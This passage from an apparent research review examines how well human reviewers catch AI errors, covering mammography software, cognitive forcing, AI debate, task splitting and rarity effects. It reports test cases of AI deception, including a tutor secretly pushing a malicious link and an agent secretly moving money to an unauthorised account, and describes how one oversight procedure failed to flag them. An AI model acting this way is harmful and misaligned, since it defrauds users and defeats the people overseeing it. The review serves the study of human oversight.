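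Most marks from software that flags suspicious areas on breast images were false. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which a radiologist rejected 97.4% of them. The review also describes US regulatory rules that address the risk of the marks narrowing radiologists' attention. Radiologists had to read the images before seeing any marks, and could not dismiss a suspicious area just because the software had left it unmarked.

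### The Swedish screening trial

Newer software has done much better in a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk. Two radiologists read the images it rated high-risk, and one read the rest.

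| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a p-value of 0.031 for the first difference. The catch rate rose without an increase in the false alarm rate, so this was a gain in discrimination, unlike the one from the early software. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&Health (2026).

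The size of the gain is hard to judge from the percentages alone. They work out to about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI-supported reading, compared with 5.0 with two radiologists. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, diagnoses between screenings should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.2, which was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers must have been slower-growing ones that would have been found later, if at all. Finding them may still help patients, but the trial couldn't count every cancer that both groups missed.

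The trial also doesn't show whether radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked, because it tested the whole workflow, including who read which images. Narrowed attention could still have caused some harm, though evidently too little to cancel the benefits.

### Specialists and lay reviewers

The Swedish radiologists could use the AI's marks without recalling more healthy women, probably partly because a radiologist can judge whether a mark shows a cancer and knows what to look for in the rest of the image. The workflow also helped by giving the riskiest images a second reading instead of relying on one person to stay alert. The AI also had a single, well-defined task.

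A lay reviewer reading a critique of a legal argument may have none of these advantages. A false objection can sound as convincing as a true one, and the reviewer may lack the knowledge to dismiss it. McAleese and colleagues found that even experienced contractors sometimes didn't know the software libraries in the code they were reviewing.

Kunar's participants were lay people, but like specialists, they had learned what the cancers looked like, and each cancer was easy to recognise once they looked at it. Their main problem was knowing where to look. By contrast, a lay reviewer of a legal argument may read the faulty sentence several times without recognising the fault.

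This could make narrowed attention less harmful for lay reviewers than for specialists. A reviewer who would catch only 5% of the unflagged errors anyway can lose at most five percentage points by ignoring them. But that reviewer also depends almost entirely on the critic to find such errors, and is poorly placed to reject its false alarms. By contrast, developers in the code-review experiment could have found the base 16 bug by running the program.

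### Separating flagged from unflagged errors

To show whether flags help, an experiment needs to report four rates and compare each with the rate for unaided reviewers judging the same outputs.

| Output | What to measure | What a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, error flagged | Catch rate | Whether reviewers use true flags |
| Wrong, error not flagged | Catch rate | Whether flags narrow the search |
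| Correct, with a false flag | False alarm rate | Whether reviewers can dismiss false flags |
| Correct, with no flag | False alarm rate | Whether flags make reviewers more suspicious in general |

Comparing flagged and unflagged errors within the aided group would mix the effect of the flag with the difficulty of the error, because an AI tends to miss errors that people also find hard. One solution is to have the AI flag as many errors as it can, then hide some of the correct flags at random. Errors with hidden flags would be as hard, on average, as those with visible flags, so the difference in catch rates would measure the effect of the flag. The experiment should also include errors the AI itself missed, since human reviewers most need to catch those.

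Researchers would need roughly 100 judgements of unflagged errors in each group to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share that reviewers catch, and more if each reviewer contributed several judgements. Tufano and colleagues' experiment has only about 55 in the group with ChatGPT's reviews. But they have published their data, so other researchers could already compare how often developers found the errors ChatGPT didn't flag, with and without its review.

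## Does answering first, reading both sides or splitting the task keep reviewers alert?

In Kunar's cancer-search experiments, people missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before the software's marks appeared. Researchers have tried similar ways to protect people's own judgement when an AI offers a complete answer. In one design, reviewers answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In another, they read arguments for both possible answers. In a third, researchers split the question into parts and reviewers answer only some of them.

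### Answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors may have to pause or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. They argue that people form a general view of how competent an AI is and then follow its suggestions out of habit, seldom thinking each one through. Cognitive forcing should break that habit by making people stop at the moment of decision.

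The experiment used 199 American online workers. Each person looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

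Buçinca and colleagues tried three kinds of forcing. Some people chose an answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their answer. Some had to press a button to see the suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

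| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The middle row is calculated from the other two. The "No AI" column covers the same meals.)

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without the AI still did far better on those meals. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered that share by about five percentage points. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time, although it would still help people catch errors.

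The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment supports cognitive forcing in general, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked or trusted a system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Kayser and colleagues also found that user ratings were a poor guide to how well X-ray explanations worked.

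Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing helped people high in the trait the most. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among those low in it. The groups differed more on the full task, which also required picking the best replacement. The share who got both right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, though the low group's rise could be due to chance.

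### Newer tests of answering first

The clearest recent support for answering first comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 160 trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios with AI advice, and another 80 worked without it. For each scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random because the silence supposedly showed a lack of engagement.

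Half of the advice was misleading. In those cases, trainees who answered before seeing the advice had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, compared with trainees who saw it first. They also had about 0.4 times the odds of copying the misleading advice completely. The comparison group could also review their answers, so a second look alone doesn't explain the benefit.

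When the advice was good, answering first lowered the odds of a correct response by about 18%. The drop could be due to chance, but the 95% interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 13% increase, so answering first quite possibly does lead to fewer correct responses. Yan points out that the experiment was not designed to show that the two orders work equally well with good advice. The "right" answers came from a panel of experts, and other teachers might defend different ones.

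In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first of three experiments, 80 people sometimes saw the advice with the photographs and sometimes had to ask for it. When they had to ask, they did so only 27% of the time. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and may have made them more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

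People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its advice than when the advice appeared automatically, so asking did not make them more critical of it. In the last experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. They followed it less, but accuracy again did not differ overall.

Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of language models' roles in decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

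Answering first can protect reviewers only if they have good reason to trust their own answer. The trainee teachers had studied education and could read the whole scenario. A lay reviewer who has guessed at a question of contract law has little reason to prefer the guess to a fluent explanation from the AI. In both of their experiments, Recchia and colleagues had all participants answer first, and most still moved towards the AI's answer. No group skipped the first answer, so the movement might have been larger without it.

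Reviewers who can't produce their own answer may still be able to respond to a question about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, and a third had to do both.

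The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding to mental load, although people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Combining the two questions brought no further benefit. As in Skitka's training experiment, what people had to think about seems to have mattered more than the interruption.

### Reading both sides

An AI's answer can also sway people because they see only the case in its favour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a proposed alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. The reviewer then has to compare the two sides. But a lay reviewer may be unable to judge either side, and the output will always include at least one argument for a wrong answer.

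Recchia and colleagues tested two-sided arguments in the first of their two experiments. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI, an OpenAI model from 2023, had chosen the right one for three of the four.

People first gave a probability for each answer. Half of them then read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. Everyone could question the AI as much as they liked before giving a final probability. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and had no outside sources to check.

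| Correct answers | |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the AI | 55% |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

The two arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but they did make people more cautious. On average, someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 74% confident in the AI's answer with the arguments, compared with about 83% without them.

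In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the AI had got wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions it had got right. If there was none, the overall gap of 4 points implies a gain of about 16 points on the wrong answers, because those made up a quarter of the questions. That would be a large improvement in the catch rate, but the result needs repeating because the analysis was exploratory.

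However, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, because they were less sure of the AI's answers, most of which were right. A system that used reviewers' confidence to decide which answers needed an expert would have to allow for this drop in confidence.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer after the AI had first chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI switched to the right answer and gave arguments for it. In 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. A model that answered consistently would have been harder to catch. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had got wrong, so only about one in five caught the error through their own questioning.

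### Two AIs in debate

In a debate, each side can also answer the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with consultancy, using claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair of statements about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the true one was that the policy restricted an existing commercial market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research.

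Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five conditions and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. People chose one of the two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short contributions. The consultant was the same model, and the researchers made it argue for the true statement half the time and the false one otherwise.

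| Correct choices | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Debate clearly improved people's answers. According to Carro and colleagues, consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The percentages correspond to 38 correct choices out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. People in this group happened to start below 50%, so if they had all chosen again at random, they would have gained nearly nine points on average. Their final score is not significantly better than chance (p is about 0.18).

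Two other groups also read a debate and chose again before discussing it with anyone. With them included, accuracy among the 324 people who read a debate rose from about 48% to 59%. That final score is well above chance, so debate probably does help, though by about 10 points rather than 16. Even with the extra people, the difference between 59% after a debate and 49% after consultancy could be due to chance, because only 80 people took part in consultancy.

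Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Voting worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate choices and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This fits the earlier point that several reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes, since discussion can lead them to make the same ones.

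### How often is the adviser wrong?

Debate beat consultancy in some earlier studies and not in others, partly because researchers chose different error rates for the adviser. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a lay reviewer accepts 80% of a single adviser's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and picks the right side of a debate 65% of the time.

| Share of adviser's answers that are right | Accuracy if reviewer always accepts | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
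|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 65% |

One side of a debate is always right and the other wrong, so the result doesn't depend on how often the AI is right, as long as the reviewer doesn't know which side the AI favours. Reviewers tend to agree with a single adviser, which is harmful when the adviser is wrong half the time and useful when it is usually right. A researcher who tested only the first row would therefore recommend debate, while one who tested only the third would recommend the single adviser or no reviewer at all.

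In every row, the reviewer catches 40% of the single adviser's wrong answers but would reject the wrong side of a debate 65% of the time. If the reviewer's job is to find rare but serious errors, debate could still be worth using despite its lower accuracy.

Carro and colleagues' consultant was wrong half the time, so following it blindly would have given a score of 50%, close to what people achieved. Recchia and colleagues' participants also got the AI's own view by questioning it, so the design mixed consultancy and debate. Their AI was wrong a quarter of the time. If it had been wrong half the time, the same 16-point gain on the questions it got wrong would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 points instead of 4, and the study might well have detected the increase.

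The earlier research broadly fits this pattern. In studies by Michael and others (2023) and Khan and others (2024), the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and debate did better. Khan and others also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, which would be expected if stronger models argue more persuasively for whichever side they are given. Kenton and others (2024) used weak language models as judges and let the consultant argue for the answer it preferred. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but judges did better with it when the consultant's preferred answer was wrong and worse when that answer was right.

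The debaters' knowledge matters too. In the studies by Michael and Khan, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so the debate gave the judge new facts. But Carro and colleagues report that in two 2022 studies by Parrish and others, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions without full access to the text. Two opposing outputs also did not significantly help the fact-checking reviewers whom Jain and colleagues tested. Carro and colleagues' own debaters had no hidden text, but they presumably knew more than the judges about subjects such as supersonic flight.

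### Splitting the question

A reviewer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge one part of it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, along with a simpler aid that showed the AI's two most likely answers. They collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long stories, logic puzzles and deception by AI assistants. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

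Forty-six people saw the AI's top two answers with brief explanations, and 59 others worked on subtasks. Both groups answered only questions on which the AI had reported low confidence, and the main comparison uses 122 of those questions. A separate group of 420 lay participants from Prolific answered questions without either aid. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

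Showing the top two answers raised individual accuracy on those questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%.

| Individual accuracy | No aid | Top two answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (p = 0.006) |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (p = 0.213) |

People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues describe as evidence of over-reliance. But on the questions that the AI got wrong, people with the aid did no worse than people without it, and may have done slightly better. That isn't over-reliance by the standard that Jain and colleagues used. Most of the benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little if any came from noticing wrong ones.

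A second suggestion was meant to keep people from fixating on the first, but in some of the puzzles and science questions, people passed over the second suggestion even though it was right. The suggestions helped most with long stories, where people could use a possible answer to work out what to look for in the text.

In the subtask design, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered each one and reported its confidence. A person had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 80%, and could overrule its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

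Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks avoided over-reliance because people didn't see the model's answers, but they also say that the screen showed a proposed answer to each subtask. The table shows how many questions each method got right, based on a majority vote where several people answered the same question.

| Type of question | No aid | Top two answers | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
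| Facts to look up (20) | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (16) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and reasoning (46) | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard expert questions (11) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception by an AI (17) | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Total (122) | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Subtasks worked best when a question split naturally into facts that people could look up one by one, as with a question about a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. People could find each date separately, and the AI could then combine them. But the numbers are very small, and the gain on facts was two questions.

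The gain on long stories is almost no evidence about human review, because GPT-5-mini passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people. The final answers were nearly all its own, and the score matches what it achieved alone.

The science questions needed several pieces of expert knowledge at once. On some of them, the AI answered every subtask confidently, asked people nothing, and still reached a wrong conclusion. (The unaided score on these questions may be a little too high, because the right answer was always the first option and people chose that option unusually often.)

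### The question that nobody asked

The deception questions asked reviewers to read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Splitting the task made reviewers do much worse on these questions. They got 9 of the 17 right without an aid and none with subtasks.

In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks was to check what the tutor was trying to achieve.

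Each later step made the omission harder to correct. The AI could answer gardening questions confidently, so it was unlikely to pass them to a person. Only 4% of subtasks in this set of conversations went to people. The answers that GPT-5-mini combined contained plenty of information about weeds but didn't address whether the tutor was trustworthy.

The same thing happened with an agent that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all itself, and left nothing the person had to do.

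A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is strange, since guessing should get about half of them right. The final answers may have discussed gardening or spreadsheets without giving a verdict, or they may always have said that nothing was suspicious. Xu and colleagues don't say which. Either way, the result reflects a failure of the procedure more than of the reviewers' attention.

The Before Takeoff checklist on Northwest Flight 255 had a similar gap, with no item for the flaps. The gardening subtasks were riskier in one respect. A pilot can learn what a fixed list leaves out, but the AI wrote a new list for each case and nobody checked whether it covered the original question.

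Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, such as whether each part of the conversation fits its stated purpose. They also propose showing reviewers the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. A simpler safeguard would be to require reviewers to answer the original question last. Nobody has yet tested these changes.

### When people are right and the AI is wrong

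All three designs are meant to preserve human judgement so that people can correct the AI. Xu and colleagues measured how often unaided people could have done so by comparing their majority vote with GPT-5-mini's answers on 952 questions across all levels of confidence.

| | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only people right | 85 | 8.9% |
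| Neither right | 211 | 22.2% |

The AI alone scored 68.9%. The best system that Xu and colleagues built for choosing between people and the AI scored 69.3%, and a perfect one would have scored 77.8%. The 0.4-point gain over the AI alone is about four questions, and their study had almost no chance of showing that such a small difference was real.

The AI was right and people were wrong on about three times as many questions as the reverse. The system therefore had to pick out the questions that people would answer better, and it did so mainly by using the AI's confidence. It sent people 9 of the 85 questions that only they got right. On the other 76, the AI's confidence averaged 70%.

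The deception questions made up a fifth of the test but a third of the cases that only people got right. In conversations with a hidden agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the talk towards a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. But on deception questions, the AI's confidence was roughly no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have picked out the conversations that needed a person.

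## Are errors missed through inattention or lack of knowledge?

Sending people the questions that an AI gets wrong helps only if they then catch the errors. Reviewers may miss an error because they don't look at it properly, or because they look and don't recognise it. Suppose a reviewer properly examines a share *a* of the errors and would recognise a share *k* of those. The catch rate is then

*ak*

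In a hypothetical example, a careless expert examines 60% of errors and recognises 90% of those, while a careful novice examines 90% and recognises 60% of those. Both catch 54% of all errors. With perfect attention, the expert would catch 90% but the novice only 60%. The result of trying to improve the catch rate therefore depends on whether reviewers miss errors through inattention or lack of knowledge.

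| Change | If reviewers are inattentive | If reviewers lack knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, warning or accountability | Catch rate rises | Little change |
| Planted errors | Catch rate rises | Little change, unless feedback teaches them something |
| Training in the subject | Little change | Catch rate rises |
| Expert reviewers | Little change | Catch rate rises |

Giving reviewers evidence is a less useful way to distinguish inattention from lack of knowledge, because evidence supplies knowledge and also makes checking quicker. Offering a bonus can also make the two causes hard to separate if it prompts reviewers to research the subject.

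### Business users paid to find fault

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried to rule out inattention and excessive trust. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each participant assessed eight analyses of sales data for a fictional television company. A language model had written the code, and participants read a plain description of its methods and results. The researchers had checked these descriptions.

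A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

They still missed a great deal. Many of the flaws were each found by only one person in ten, and some that could have led to a bad business decision were found by nobody. Virk and Liu report how many people caught each flaw, but not the overall share of flaws missed. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because their list includes every flaw that any participant or researcher thought of.

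In one task, the AI had to estimate the gain from choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Half the participants missed this error. In another, the AI looked for the best level of spending only within the range the company had already tried, and all ten participants missed the error. Noticing either flaw requires no knowledge of data science. Most participants also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a factor marketing people know about.

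Virk and Liu conclude that neither overconfidence nor missing technical knowledge fully explains the results. They think people struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. A second survey gives this some support. When the AI's answer appeared as separate steps, 8 of 9 people noticed the problem with the single price, compared with 5 of 10 before. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only 4 of 9 noticed it. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that a clearer layout can help people use knowledge they already have.

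Every group got the warning and the bonus, so the study can't show whether they made a difference. The bonus averaged only $1.80 per person. The study does show that motivated people can miss simple flaws.

Overseers can also miss errors because they put effort into the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI that was writing code. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Even with a larger bonus, they would not have known which evidence to look for.

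Other results fit better with the view that reviewers miss errors because they lack knowledge. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier oversight experiments and found that the reviewers probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge that the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The fact-checking reviewers whom Jain and colleagues tested also seem to have improved with practice.

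### Experts who follow wrong advice

If lack of knowledge were the main problem, experts should catch many more errors than lay people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people from Prolific in *AI Knows Best?*. Everyone had a short lesson on praising students effectively, which means crediting a specific effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether tutors' replies to a student met that standard. GPT-4's advice was right on 80% of the replies.

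The published overall averages include tasks that people did without AI. The table shows those tasks separately, and its figures for work with AI are averages across the four ways of presenting the advice.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Wrong decisions where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
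| Accuracy | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

Wrong advice misled both groups, but it misled the lay people more. The lay people were still more accurate overall because they also followed more of the right advice. On these figures, the tutors would be more accurate only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

However, this is weak evidence about knowledge, because without AI the tutors did no better than the lay people. Their training seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at the task. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that sceptical lay reviewers caught more of the AI's mistakes.

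*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and others in which expertise mattered more. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
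|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Long experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

Teachers can miss wrong advice even when they have everything they need to check it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons visible. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and kept only the 26 changes that a person could verify from the video without outside knowledge. Participants were told to verify the scores and not copy them, but they caught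 only 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the misses may have been reasonable disagreements.

A third cause of missed errors is that people recognise the right answer but then give it up. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

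Average accuracy fell from 81% to 58% as the AI got worse. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and those answers did not become significantly less accurate. But after seeing the AI's advice on the last ten recordings, they were right only 52% of the time. They had listened to the recordings and often reached the right answer, so neither inattention nor lack of knowledge explains why they changed correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

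Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had got worse, though 18 did when asked directly about changes. The final ten recordings also had mismatched sound and images, so the AI's errors may not explain the whole result.

Experts can also rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Choosing experts as reviewers therefore changes the mix of mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will know when to disagree with the AI.

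### Warnings, accountability and pay

Warnings have had mixed effects. Skitka's "Verify" prompt and Kupfer and colleagues' warning to recruiters did not improve decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task. In two, people who received a warning followed fewer wrong recommendations. In the third, a general warning did not stop people following wrong recommendations while the AI was helping, but they repeated its mistakes less when they later worked alone.

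Telling people that an AI is less accurate can have a similar effect to a warning. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students matched faces with help from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. In different parts of the task, the researchers told them that the AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy.

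When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high with the 70% claim as with the 95% claim. When the AI was right, the odds were about 0.8 times as high. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People seem to have become more willing to reject the AI's advice in general, which is consistent with a shift in criterion. A warning can therefore help people catch more errors without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

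In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance during simulated flights with automated aids. This made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

This could mean that accountability works once a person has accepted it, but pilots who are already careful may also be more likely to feel accountable. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the results, and they had not randomly assigned which pilots felt accountable. Kupfer and colleagues' notice about legal responsibility also didn't change behaviour. An organisation can't assume that its reviewers feel responsible just because a policy makes them responsible.

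Some of the pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues that would have supported the automation's message. Asking reviewers afterwards what they checked is therefore an unreliable way to hold them accountable.

The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that pay can help when people are able to check. Pay should help much less when *k* is low, though no experiment described here has varied pay and knowledge together.

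### When errors are rare

Even people who know exactly what they are looking for miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar cites the classic example, a visual search experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* attributes the experiment to Wolfe and others.

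The effect also occurs in tasks closer to reviewing. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites experiments by Papesh and Goldinger in which people checked whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Other studies have found the effect in professionals, including radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

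Adding reviewers may not help if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students learned to recognise cancerous blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Combining seven students' answers by majority vote raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

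Part of the effect may be a sensible response to the odds. If errors are rare, a slightly suspicious output is probably still correct. In signal detection terms, a reviewer who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best criterion for accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
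|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer pays full attention and has the same knowledge throughout, but catches only a tenth of the errors when one output in a hundred is wrong. A bonus for accuracy would encourage this behaviour. To raise the catch rate, the bonus would have to penalise a missed error more than a false alarm.

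People seem to be responding to more than the odds, though. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a coloured letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering explained most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. Everyone can recognise a T, so this is good evidence for inattention. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because the models they compared often fitted almost equally well.

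Stopping the search too soon can't be the only reason reviewers miss more rare targets. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to find a T on one of the sides. They missed more of the targets when targets were rare, even though they spent no less time searching.

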